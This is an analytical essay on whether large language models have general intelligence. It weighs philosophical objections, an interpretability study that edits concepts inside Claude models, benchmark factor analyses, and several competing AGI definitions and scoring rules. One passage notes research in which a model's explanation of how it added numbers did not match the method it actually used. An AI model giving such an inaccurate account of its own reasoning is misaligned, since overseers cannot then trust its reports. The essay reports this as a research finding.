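The phrase "stochastic parrot" comes from a 2021 paper that the linguist Emily Bender co-wrote. To call an LLM a stochastic parrot is to claim both that it stitches together patterns from its training text and that it does so without any connection to what the words mean. Chen and colleagues answer that LLMs now solve new problems, and the mathematical results support this. But a good enough rule book would let Searle solve new problems too, so their reply addresses the claim about stitching but not the one about meaning. Bender (2026) still classes LLMs as "synthetic media generating machines", along with programs that create images and video.

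The Comment's reply to the world-model objection is also incomplete. Critics say that LLMs lack the internal representation of their surroundings that real understanding requires. Chen and colleagues answer that a system has a world model if it can predict what would happen in different circumstances. An LLM can tell you, for instance, that a glass will probably break if dropped on a stone floor but survive if dropped on a cushion. Ali Hasan, another commenter at Daily Nous, points out that this definition conflicts with the Chinese room argument, and that Chen and colleagues don't address the conflict.

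Block's table is a simpler case of the same difficulty. Its programmers would have stored sensible answers to questions about dropped glasses, so the table has a world model by the Comment's definition. But it doesn't have one if a world model must be something inside the system that represents the world.

A taxi driver might know the map of a city, while a visitor has memorised an enormous list of routes, including a detour for every possible road closure. They would give the same directions in every case you asked about. The difference would appear if you could alter their memories. Removing one bridge from the driver's map would change every route that used it, whereas changing one entry in the visitor's list would change only one answer.

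So a system could answer counterfactual questions correctly without having a world model. Correct answers are still good evidence of one in any real system, because real systems can't store a long enough list of answers. A more direct test is to find the internal state that stands for some fact, alter it, and see whether many answers change together in the right way. Researchers can't do this just by asking an LLM questions, but they can do it by editing the numbers inside the LLM.

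### Changing what a model has in mind

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, did this to several of Anthropic's Claude models. An LLM processes text through a series of layers and, at each position in the text, passes a long list of numbers from one layer to the next. Call the list h. The researchers measured how small changes to h at a given layer affect the model's final layer, at that position and later ones, and averaged the effect over a thousand texts:

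J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h.

Multiplying h by J, then applying the step that normally turns the final layer into token scores, gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. The top-scoring words are roughly those that the model is disposed to say at some point, even if it never says them. Each word also has a direction, v, along which h can contain more or less of it. To exchange "spider" for "ant", the researchers measured the amounts of the two, c_spider and c_ant, and swapped them while leaving the rest of h alone:

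h′ = h + (c_ant − c_spider)(v_spider − v_ant).

The table gives some of their examples.

| Task | Swap | Answer before | Answer after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give the number of legs on the animal that spins webs | spider → ant | 8 | 6 |
| Finish a couplet whose first line ends in "night" | fight → light | "coming fight" | "morning light" |
| Name a famous author in the language of a Spanish passage | Spanish → French | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |

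In the first example, the word "spider" appears in neither the question nor the answer. The model worked out the animal as a step towards the number. Across 50 questions with a hidden step like this, the swap made the model favour the answer that matched it in 70 per cent of trials with Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54 per cent with the smaller Haiku 4.5.

The swap might change the answer directly, because the "spider" direction might already partly encode "8". To check, the researchers also swapped the answers themselves. Swapping the hidden concept took effect at earlier layers than swapping the answer, which suggests that the model identifies the animal before it computes the number of legs.

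Another experiment closely resembles removing the bridge from the taxi driver's map. The researchers replaced the model's concept of France with that of China, making the same swap in questions about the capital, the language and the continent, and the model gave China's capital, language and continent. But across countries, months, animals and number words, such swaps succeeded in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when the researchers doubled their strength. They worked best for countries and poorly for number words. Most failures occurred where the method had hardly detected the original concept, so they may reflect the limits of the method as much as those of the model.

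One arithmetic problem gave a clearer result. When Opus 4.5 was asked for (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, its highest-scoring word was 21 in one layer, 42 in a later layer and 49 in a still later one. This resembles the pupil who multiplies 23 by 47 through partial products rather than the one who memorised the answer.

The researchers also suppressed the ten strongest of these word directions at each position. At the heaviest suppression, Sonnet 4.5's accuracy on questions with a hidden step fell almost to zero, and it became worse than the unmodified Haiku 4.5 at translation and summarising. But its score on MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam, hardly changed. This directly supports the critics of benchmarks, because it shows that a model can lose most of its ability to reason silently through two steps and still get nearly the same exam score.

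Anthropic sells these models, so outside checks matter. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replicated some of the findings on an open-weight model (in Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026, *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*). Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on another open model. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that their method finds only concepts that a single token can name, and that the directions in the model's activity that correspond to these concepts account for less than a tenth of its variation.

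Researchers can't rely on a model's own account of how it reached an answer. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, neuroscientists whose theory of conscious access inspired the study, mention research from 2025 in which an LLM's explanation of how it added two numbers bore little resemblance to the method it had used. They note that people also invent explanations for their own actions.

The swaps show that at least some LLM answers come from a process quite unlike Block's table, which has no "spider" entry that someone could change to alter the number of legs. They also show that Claude identifies the animal before giving the number of legs, which Vannacci's explanation leaves out. A system trained to predict tokens could have learnt to go straight from "spins webs" to "8", and nobody could have told from the training formula which method Claude would learn. For Feser, the question is whether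 a state that helps to answer questions about a country's capital, language and continent is a concept of that country. Such a state does some of what a concept does. Searle's argument is unaffected, because he could carry out every swap with pencil and paper and still understand nothing.

### What a functionalist can ask for

Salvaggio blames functionalism for the belief that a machine is intelligent if it consistently behaves as if it were, but that belief is closer to behaviourism, since functionalists also care how inner states affect one another. Block's lookup table and his Aunt Bertha could give identical replies, but only Aunt Bertha has a state that plays the role of doubt, which bad news can produce and which makes her check her facts. A functionalist can therefore deny that the table is intelligent without appealing to what it is made of.

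Block reports that when he described a person-like robot run by tiny people, functionalists often took the behavioural view themselves, answering that inner differences which never affect behaviour are irrelevant to intelligence. If the table example works, they can't use that defence.

The Comment's point that intelligence doesn't depend on the material is a good reason not to disqualify silicon, but evidence other than behaviour can still count. Dehaene and Naccache, for example, regard the difference between neurons and computer hardware as largely irrelevant to whether a machine could be conscious, but they still examine how Claude is organised. They find a close parallel to the brain in how it shares information between tasks, but no enduring memory of events and little of the self-sustaining activity that keeps a thought going in a brain. A functionalist who believes that general intelligence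 requires an enduring memory of events can therefore deny that Claude is generally intelligent, however well it does in an exam.

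## The case that the question has no useful answer

Chen and colleagues answer yes, their critics mostly answer no, and some people reject the question. Yann LeCun denies that any intelligence is general. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan deny that reaching AGI would change much. Geoffrey Irving and Helen Toner think the concept of AGI used to be clear enough but no longer is. Someone can accept one of these claims and reject the others.

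### Are humans general?

LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, said on a podcast in December 2025 that "there is no such thing as general intelligence". According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he thinks that human intelligence is highly specialised and only seems general to us. He gives the example of chess, where playing well requires searching a huge tree of possible moves, which we don't have the memory to do.

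Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including LeCun, argue in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) that human intelligence is specialised. They say that Magnus Carlsen, often considered the best chess player ever, is good at chess only compared with other people, because it isn't hard to write a program that plays far better. Tasks like walking and seeing feel easy, they argue, because evolution specialised us for them. They reject the objection that humans are general because an educated adult can do many kinds of task and people can train for anything from plumbing to advanced mathematics. They consider this reasoning circular, since it defines generality by what humans do.

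Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, answered that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with *universal* intelligence. He accepts that any finite system has to specialise to some extent, which follows from the no-free-lunch theorem. Suppose you have seen the digits 0, 1, 0, 1 and have to guess whether the next is 0 or 1. If every sequence is equally likely, half of them continue with 0 and half with 1, so no method beats tossing a coin. A learner can do well only by expecting some patterns more than others, and it will do badly wherever those expectations are wrong.

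Hassabis says that brains are general in the way a Turing machine is. A Turing machine is an idealised computer with unlimited memory. He thinks that brains and today's large AI models both approximate one, and that they could learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data.

Goldfeder and colleagues reply that we never have enough time or memory, so we can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. For example, a rule that answers yes or no for every combination of ten yes-or-no facts must give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 answers, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴, or about 10³⁰⁸, such rules. Nearly all have no pattern, so you could learn one only by memorising most of its answers.

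The appeal to Turing machines seems too weak for Hassabis's purpose. A 1980s home computer with enough memory would also qualify, and nobody thinks it had general intelligence. Kenny Easwaran adds in the Daily Nous discussion that a universal Turing machine can run any other machine's program but usually runs it much more slowly, which could make it much less intelligent.

Hassabis has a better argument: people invented chess, science and the Boeing 747 with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering. Goldfeder and colleagues say that people adapt well only within the range of tasks they evolved for. If that range includes aircraft design, it is wide enough to call "general", just as we call a hospital general even if it doesn't do heart transplants.

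Goldfeder and colleagues expect the objection that they are arguing about a word. They answer that words matter when they name the goal of a whole field, and that people who think humans are general tend to set the goal too narrowly, as copying humans. This is a reason to build something other than a copy of humans, but one can still ask whether LLMs can do what people can do.

LeCun objects to the word "general", but he still answers the question of whether AI has reached the human level, and his answer is no. Columbia Engineering reports that he hates the term AGI but thinks machines can reach human-level intelligence. At Davos in January 2026, he and Hassabis separately said that LLMs are not a path to human-level intelligence, despite their quarrel about the concept of general intelligence (Fortune, 2026). The Decoder reports that he has also suggested current LLMs aren't intelligent,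 because real intelligence shows in solving new problems without prior training.

In place of AGI, Goldfeder and colleagues propose "superhuman adaptable intelligence". A system has it if it can adapt to outperform humans at any task they can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks they can't do. They would measure it by how quickly the system learns new skills. They expect specialised systems to outperform general ones, and argue against using the same AI to fold proteins and laundry. But a system that can learn to beat humans at any human task sounds very general, and this standard sounds more demanding than most definitions of AGI. They also criticise other definitions for being hard to assess, yet leave open how to decide which tasks are useful.

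### Would anything change on the day?

Kapoor and Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, published *AGI is not a milestone* in AI Snake Oil in May 2025, when some commentators were calling OpenAI's o3 model AGI. They contrast AGI with the first nuclear weapon, which clearly worked and quickly changed the world. They think that no level of AI capability stands out as the obvious threshold for AGI, and that crossing any particular one would have no immediate effect.

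They think the economic effects will be slow because a technology changes an economy only as people adopt it. Companies have to develop products, train staff and reorganise their work, and governments have to write new rules. This took decades for electricity, computing and the internet. Even during the Industrial Revolution, which was remarkable for how long growth continued, annual growth averaged below 3 per cent.

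Kapoor and Narayanan do not expect AI to suddenly become more dangerous, because they distinguish capability from power. Capability is how well a system can solve the tasks it is given, while power is what it can change in the world, which depends partly on what people connect it to and allow it to do. The same model has much more power with a company's bank password than without it. They believe people can keep withholding power from AI systems, however capable the systems become.

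They also explain why no definition would let us recognise AGI when it arrived:

- **Definitions by impact**, such as outperforming humans at most economically valuable work, describe the state of the world as well as the system. Whether AI can replace a medical researcher depends partly on whether we let it run experiments on people, and we shouldn't.
- **Definitions by internal workings**, such as whether a system really understands causes, are hard to apply because researchers can't easily observe those workings.
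- **Definitions by behaviour** mostly come down to benchmark scores, and developers can raise a score without making the system more useful.

To show how little we would learn from calling a system AGI, they imagine a much better o3. It could find any web page it needed, and if asked to play chess, it would download a chess engine and play at a superhuman level. It would satisfy some definitions of AGI. But it could not acquire lasting skills from experience without retraining, and they expect it would fail badly at many real jobs.

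The claim about slow adoption is the easiest to dispute. Factories had to be rebuilt before electricity made them much more productive, but an AI system that could itself redesign products and reorganise offices might shorten the delay. Kapoor and Narayanan would answer that laws, habits and institutions determine how quickly AI is adopted. But they admit they could be wrong about AI systems that improve their own successors, and they want early warning of such systems. They argue that "AGI" wouldn't provide that warning, because a system could meet the definition without being close to improving itself, or be close to improving itself without meeting the definition.

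Even if the essay is right about all of this, the question still has an answer. Nothing special happens on the day a girl becomes as tall as her mother, but we can still measure whether she has. Chen and colleagues don't define intelligence by its economic effects, so they could accept most of the essay. They would only have to give up the suggestion that the arrival of AGI is a turning point.

### A word that worked better from far away

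Irving, an AI safety researcher, compares AGI with driving towards the Bay Area. "The Bay Area" is a clear enough destination for a driver leaving Chicago, but once she reaches Oakland she needs a street address. Similarly, the term "AGI" is clear enough while AI is far from it, but becomes too vague as AI gets close.

Toner, who works on AI policy, calls AGI a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas. When AI could only do things like filter spam or read postcodes, the term was a useful way to refer to something much broader, and its exact meaning didn't matter. Now AI meets some people's definitions but falls far short of others'. Toner thinks the term stopped being useful in 2022, when ChatGPT was clearly general in some sense but below human level in most ways.

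She suggests naming the development that matters, such as AI that does all of AI research, AI that adapts as well as a person, AI that could keep itself running without us, or AI that is conscious. She still accepts "superintelligence" for something well beyond today's systems, because although the term is also vague, what it describes is far enough away for the term to be useful. One of her readers doubts it will stay useful, because people are already using that word loosely too.

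*Turing cycles* argues instead that if human-level intelligence is a loose collection of abilities, it was one even when AI was far from reaching it, so the answer is yes in one sense and no in another. The post also warns that twentieth-century intelligence testing tempted people to treat intelligence as one thing.

Toner's argument depends on the factual claim that AI progress has been jagged, meaning that AI became excellent at some tasks while remaining poor at others. If all of its abilities had risen together, as they do from mouse to chimpanzee to human, AI would have met the various definitions at about the same time, and the fuzziness would hardly have mattered. Psychologists have spent more than a century developing methods to measure how closely abilities correlate.

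### The general factor

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests seem unrelated. He proposed that the tests all draw on a single factor, *g*, for general intelligence.

Factor analysis is the family of methods for finding such a factor. In a common version, principal component analysis, researchers rescale the tests so that each has the same average and spread, then calculate how strongly each pair of tests is correlated. Next they look for the weighted total of the test scores that captures as much as possible of the variation between people. If K tests all have the same positive correlation r with one another, the share of the variation that this total captures is

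(1 + (K − 1)r) / K.

Ten unrelated tests (r = 0) give 10 per cent, and ten tests that measure exactly the same thing (r = 1) give 100 per cent. A correlation of 0.45 gives about 50 per cent, the middle of the usual human range of 40 to 60 per cent.

Psychologists agree about the correlations but not about their cause. Spearman thought of *g* as a kind of mental energy. Godfrey Thomson argued that each test uses many small abilities, and that scores correlate because the tests share some of them. On Thomson's view, *g* summarises the scores without causing them, much as a price index summarises prices.

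David Krakauer of the Santa Fe Institute applied the method to AI in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, with models in place of people and benchmarks in place of mental tests. He collected results on 14 benchmarks for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025. More than half of the possible scores were missing, so his main analysis uses the 19 models that had scores on five benchmarks covering general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and advanced science. One component, which he calls G, accounted for 90 per cent of the variation in their scores.

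Some of this is only because newer models are better at everything. Krakauer therefore fitted a trend line to each benchmark and analysed how far each model scored above or below what its release date predicted. G still accounted for 77 per cent. He cites an earlier analysis of 591 models that found 66 per cent.

The "fall" in his title comes from dividing the models into periods. These are the results on four of the benchmarks:

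| Period of release | Models | Share captured by G |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 64% |

Krakauer thinks that abilities began to separate as companies trained models to reason at length, use tools or specialise in code. But the 64 per cent figure rests on four models, too few for his significance test, which shuffled the scores 10,000 times to see what could arise by chance. The general factor, g, passed this test in all seven analyses where he could run it, and a second factor never did.

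On the five-benchmark set, G fell from 92 to 77 per cent between the two middle periods, with seven models in each. Krakauer calls this real divergence. G could also have fallen because the models became more alike in overall ability, as their average score rose from 59 to 80 per cent and left less room for differences. Similarly, height predicts basketball skill much better in the whole population than among professionals, who are nearly all tall.

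He also subtracts G from the scores and finds that the remaining correlations are mostly negative, averaging −0.24. He concludes that models gain one kind of skill partly at the expense of another. But the subtraction almost guarantees this result, because a model that scores above its overall level on one test must score below it on others. With K equally weighted tests, the average remaining correlation should be about −1/(K − 1), which is −0.25 for five tests. The positive correlations that remain, between competition mathematics and advanced science and between school arithmetic and programming, may mean more.

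A strong G describes how models differ from one another, not how good they are, so it doesn't show that AI has human-level intelligence. Researchers have found evidence of a general factor even in mice. A strong G also doesn't refute Toner, because all the benchmarks were exam-like tests of computer tasks. It suggests that a model that beats its contemporaries on one such test will probably beat them on the others, but the definitions of AGI differ mainly over abilities outside these tests, such as learning on the job or handling objects.

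### Measuring generality instead

Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, would stop asking whether a model is intelligent and ask how widely and reliably it performs. They think that tests of intelligence usually assume three things: that a system should do many kinds of task, that some fixed set of tasks represents intelligence, and that intelligence is a real property which explains the results. They keep only the first assumption. A model's generality is then its expected score

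E(M) = average of f_M(t), over tasks t drawn from Q,

where f_M(t) is how well model M does on task t, from 0 to 1, and Q says how often each kind of task comes up.

An average score doesn't show which problems a model can solve. Suppose one model solves every problem in the easier half of a set and none in the harder half, while another solves half the problems at every level of difficulty. Both score 50 per cent, but only the first model's successes can be predicted from a problem's difficulty. Dhar and colleagues therefore add a measure of how widely a model's successes are spread across difficulty levels, and count a narrower spread as more general. By their formula, the first model is twice as general as the second if difficulty runs evenly from 0 to 10. But a model that could solve only the easiest tenth of the problems would be about eleven times as general as the first, so the measure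 makes sense only alongside the average.

They argue that intelligence tests mislead, and show as evidence that models' scores on the ARC-AGI puzzles did not match their ranking on LMArena, a website where people choose between models' answers. This is a good reason not to rely on one test, but it doesn't show that there is no common factor. Krakauer's results suggest there is one, at least as a summary in Thomson's sense.

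The proposal also requires someone to choose Q. Current LLMs are extremely general if Q consists of exam questions, but they probably score much lower if it consists of everything an office manager does in a month, including remembering which colleagues have fallen out. Dhar and colleagues ask for a diverse and representative sample, but people who disagree about AGI will disagree about what is representative. To use the measure, they at least have to state which tasks they chose.

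### When vagueness does harm

Chen and colleagues respond to complaints about vagueness by pointing out that "life" and "health" are also vague but still useful. Biologists disagree about whether viruses are alive, but they can still study viruses, and they know that cats are alive and stones are not. Toner agrees that vague concepts can be useful, but disagrees with Chen and colleagues about whether today's AI is a clear case, like a cat, or a borderline one, like a virus.

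The best answer about a borderline case is often a description. A virus has genes and evolves, but it has to use a cell's machinery to reproduce. Once we know this, it matters little whether we call it alive. Likewise, "yes in one sense and no in another" is a useful answer about AI if we explain both senses.

Vagueness does harm when something important depends on whether a case meets the definition. "Death" is vague in ordinary speech, but a surgeon removing organs for a transplant needs an exact criterion. So do two companies whose contract changes when one of them builds AGI. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, notes that OpenAI and Microsoft agreed on a threshold of $100 billion in profits, which is exact but a poor measure of intelligence. Forecasts have the same problem, because two people who expect the same future could still give dates for AGI ten years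 apart.

Vague promises are also hard to check. AI Now cites Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who dismissed the climate harm from data centres, arguing that people won't cooperate to solve climate change anyway. In AI Now's account of his reasoning, AGI has the best chance of solving it, so we should build more data centres. Nobody can estimate whether AGI's benefits would outweigh that harm without knowing what AGI would be able to do.

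## Which human sets the standard

Most definitions of AGI compare a machine with "humans" but don't specify which humans. Fletcher and Khan (2026) point out in *Pathways to AGI* that the definitions from OpenAI, Google and Microsoft could each refer to the best human at a task, a randomly chosen one or an average. They add that some discussions compare AI with the whole of humanity.

Two people can agree about everything an AI system can do and still disagree about whether it has reached the human level, because one compares it with a single person and the other with a hospital's entire staff. Chen and colleagues compare LLMs with individual people. They require breadth and depth without setting a threshold, and they accept a system that can't do some of what an ordinary person can. Four other well-known definitions are more demanding.

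### Skilled adults

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, rate AI systems by how well they perform and how general they are. The team worked at Google DeepMind and included Shane Legg. To count as general, a system must handle a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. Its level is the standard it reaches on most of them:

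| Level | Performance on most tasks |
|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human |
| Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| Expert | At least the 90th percentile |
| Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile |
| Superhuman | Better than all humans |

Morris and colleagues rated ChatGPT and its rivals as "Emerging AGI" in September 2023. Those models wrote short essays and simple code competently, but were not yet competent at most other tasks. Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI, reports in *Do we already have AGI?* that a 2025 update of their paper kept this rating. Morris and colleagues think the "Competent AGI" level best fits what many people previously meant by AGI.

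The Competent level is harder to reach than "50th percentile" suggests, because the percentiles only count people who have the relevant skill. Suppose 1 per cent of adults can read Latin. A system that translates Latin better than half of them does better than 99.5 per cent of all adults. A Competent AGI would resemble a middling professional in most fields at once, which no person does. So if Chen and colleagues are right that general intelligence shouldn't require meeting a standard no individual human meets, even the Competent level is too high.

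Todd argues that AI should be compared with skilled people because employers don't choose workers at random. This is a good reason if we want to know whether AI can replace workers, but a worse one if we want to know whether it is intelligent, since being unable to do a radiologist's job doesn't make a plumber less intelligent.

The word "most" is also so broad that a system competent at 60 per cent of cognitive tasks and one competent at 95 per cent would both be Competent AGI. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) proposes five levels of generality. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), they object that Morris and colleagues allow only two, "narrow" and "general".

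### Most paid work

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The humans are presumably the people who already do the work, so the charter also compares AI with a different expert in each field. Morris and colleagues think this definition best matches their Virtuoso level, the 99th percentile. But "outperform humans" could mean doing better than a typical worker, which would put the definition much closer to Competent.

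They have two complaints about the charter. Some abilities we associate with intelligence, such as emotional understanding, may have no clear market value. And a system's economic impact depends partly on what people allow it to do, as Kapoor and Narayanan also argue.

"Most" is ambiguous here too, because one can count jobs or money. Fletcher and Khan describe a test proposed by Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, in which an AI passes for a given job if an employer hires it without knowing that it is an AI. Mann would say that "transformative AI" had arrived once AI could pass this test for half of all jobs, weighted by money. In an economy of 60 carers earning £20,000 each and 40 programmers earning £60,000 each, an AI that could replace only the programmers would cover 40 per cent of the jobs but two-thirds of the pay. It would therefore meet Mann's threshold, but not if every job counted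 equally.

Todd takes the charter to mean that you would rather hire an AI than a person for almost any job, and he thinks AI has clearly not reached that point.

### Any cognitive task

Demis Hassabis sets the broadest requirement of the five, that AGI should be able to do any cognitive task humans can do. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori et al., 2026), a paper from his company, similarly refers to "all the cognitive capabilities that humans have". Taken literally, either wording includes whatever the best mathematician, novelist and negotiator can do.

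Burnell and colleagues propose a lower standard for testing. They would give the same tasks, instructions and tools to AI systems and to a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school. The tasks would cover ten faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition, executive functions (such as planning), problem solving and social cognition. They would score a system on each faculty by the percentage of people it outperforms. They have not published results for any model.

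They write that a system which lags behind humans in even one faculty cannot match the generality of human intelligence. A system above the median in all ten, on the other hand, would match the capabilities of at least half the sample. This is true of each faculty taken separately, but it isn't true of whole people. Suppose the ten scores follow bell curves and every pair has a correlation of 0.5. The share of people who are above the median in all n faculties is then

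1 / (n + 1),

which is one person in eleven when n is ten. The other ten people are below the median in something. By the same calculation, a system exactly at the median in everything would equal or beat only one person in eleven across the board. So "average at everything" doesn't describe a typical adult, and a rule that disqualifies a machine for one below-average faculty would disqualify most of us.

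None of these definitions requires AGI to surpass humanity as a whole. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), also mostly at Google DeepMind, use "superintelligence" in *From AGI to ASI* for systems more capable than large organisations of people. They still treat human-level AGI as something that may arrive within the next decade, even though they mention the hundreds of mathematical manuscripts that OpenAI's unreleased model produced.

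### Ten abilities and a score

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) goes further than the others by publishing scores. It defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". Its list of abilities comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built from a century of factor analysis of human test results. Each of ten broad abilities is worth 10 points, and 100 points means AGI. Gary Marcus is one of the paper's 33 authors.

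| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find spelling mistakes | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a word problem about pens | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip around the available flights | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Put nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
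| Long-term memory storage | Recall an address from earlier in the day | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Think of many uses for a pencil | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find a path through a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Say which note is higher | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Draw circles quickly with a mouse | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5 did worst at long-term memory storage, the ability to keep new information from recent experience. Like GPT-4, it scored zero on all three parts. It also scored low on retrieval, which includes avoiding false statements, because it frequently hallucinated, as GPT-4 did.

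Hendrycks and colleagues say that 100 per cent represents someone who has mastered everything tested, which is a higher standard than having a degree. Their sample questions include the shape of a sulphur tetrafluoride molecule and an integral from zero to infinity, and many history professors would get both wrong. Burnell and colleagues cite the paper among earlier efforts that they say lack robust comparisons with human performance. Without those comparisons, we don't know whether a typical graduate would score 95 or 75, so the paper doesn't show that 57 per cent is a little over half of what an educated person would score.

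The choice of abilities also affects the total. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) notes that the team left out six of the theory's sixteen broad abilities because they are physical or sensory. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) credits the team for taking its list from an existing theory, since a developer can't then pass by picking the tests its model is good at. But it notes that covering ten areas is different from coping with unfamiliar conditions in any of them, and that someone still had to choose the weights and adapt the tests.

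No model from 2026 has an official score. Hendrycks and colleagues' website for the definition still shows only GPT-4 and GPT-5. Todd expects that GPT-5.4 in a good harness would do better, especially on memory, but doubts that it would reach 100 per cent in every ability.

### Adding up uneven abilities

Hendrycks and colleagues call GPT-5's profile "jagged". It scored full marks in mathematics and nothing in memory storage, so its overall score depends heavily on the rule for combining the ten ability scores. The rule would hardly matter for a system that scored 60 per cent on every ability, because its average and its lowest score would both be 60.

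Consider a system that scores 100 per cent on nine abilities and 0 on the tenth. Its average is

(9 × 100 + 0) / 10 = 90.

Its minimum is 0. So is its geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root:

(100⁹ × 0)^(1/10) = 0.

Averaging the scores lets strengths make up for weaknesses, while taking the minimum counts only the weakest ability. Hendrycks and colleagues use the average but warn that it can mislead. For example, they say a system with no memory storage could score 90 per cent overall but would have a form of amnesia. They recommend reporting all ten scores as well as the total. They also compare a mind to an engine, whose power depends on its weakest parts, but this comparison fits the minimum better than the average.

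Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, tries to find a compromise. He uses the family of generalised means,

M(p) = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + s₁₀ᵖ) / 10)^(1/p),

where the s's are the ten scores. Setting p to 1 gives the ordinary average, and letting p approach 0 gives the geometric mean. Lower values penalise weak spots more and more, and M(p) approaches the minimum as p falls without limit. Fourati averages M(p) over all values of p from −1 to 1. On this measure GPT-5 falls from 58 per cent (he starts from a slightly higher total than the published 57) to 24, and GPT-4 falls from 27 to 7.

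The compromise has a technical problem with zeros. Fourati reports a geometric mean of 16 per cent for GPT-5, although the true value is 0, because he replaces every zero with a tiny positive number to keep it from making the whole mean 0. A number a thousand times smaller would have given 8 per cent. His combined measure is less sensitive to this choice, but the geometric mean is a poor guide when a score is close to zero. Fourati also imagines a successor to GPT-5 whose memory storage improves from 0 to 30 per cent with no other changes. With the published scores, the average would rise from 57 to 60, while the geometric mean would rise from 0 to 54. Neither increase seems a good measure of what the improvement would be worth.

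### What amnesia shows

In 1953 a surgeon removed part of both temporal lobes from Henry Molaison, a 27-year-old American with severe epilepsy. For the remaining 55 years of his life, Molaison could hardly form lasting memories of new events or facts, but he could still hold a conversation, and his IQ was above average.

Molaison would have scored close to zero on memory storage. The averaging rule would lower his overall score by about ten points, but under the minimum or the geometric mean, a memory score of exactly zero would make his overall score zero. Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind from infancy, would also get zero overall under those two rules because she would have scored zero for visual and auditory processing. She graduated from Radcliffe College and wrote several books, so the stricter rules are useless for deciding who is intelligent.

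They are more useful for deciding what someone can do without help. Molaison could not live alone, and his good results on other tests did not make up for that. An employer hiring someone to run an office for a month would be right to reject him because of his memory. Chen and colleagues can be right that an LLM with no lasting memory is intelligent, as Molaison was, and their critics can also be right that, like him, it can't do what a healthy adult does.

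An LLM, at least one without saved notes, is surprisingly similar to Molaison. Both keep a large store of old knowledge but fail to add new experience to it. A defender of the stricter rules might object that Molaison had 27 years of ordinary learning behind him, but an LLM also acquired its knowledge earlier, during training.

Keller's case raises a different problem for these rules, because she read with her fingers and nobody would call that an illusion. Hendrycks and colleagues think similar substitutes in AI, which they call "capability contortions", create a brittle illusion of general ability. For example, a developer may load an entire codebase into a model's working memory because the model can't remember it from yesterday, or let the model search the web because its recall is unreliable. But a substitute is only a problem if it works less well. Hendrycks and colleagues do argue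 that long inputs stop working for tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context. This is a claim about performance, so researchers can test it by giving models longer tasks.

Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including its built-in tools, and give people the same tools. This seems fair. If a model can use a notebook, the people it is compared with should have one too, which might also improve Molaison's result.

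### GPT-6 Astra under five definitions

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) compares Astra's published results with tests that researchers have proposed. The results include a score of 97.6 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. Astra also scored 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use, and 57.9 per cent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests command-line work. On the ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games, it scored 62.7 or 99.9 per cent, depending on the harness.

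None of these scores places Astra directly on any of the five scales, so the verdicts below are inferences from incomplete evidence.

| Definition | Human for comparison | Verdict | Missing evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues: breadth and depth | An individual person | Yes | Tests of conversation and creative writing on Astra itself |
| OpenAI's charter: most valuable work | The people who do each job | Probably no | A comparison with workers in most occupations |
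| Morris and colleagues: Competent AGI | The median skilled adult | Unclear | Percentiles among skilled adults on most cognitive tasks |
| Hendrycks and colleagues: 100 per cent on ten abilities | A highly proficient, well-educated adult | Probably no | All ten scores, especially memory storage |
| Hassabis: any cognitive task | Whoever can do the task | Probably no | Tests of learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition |

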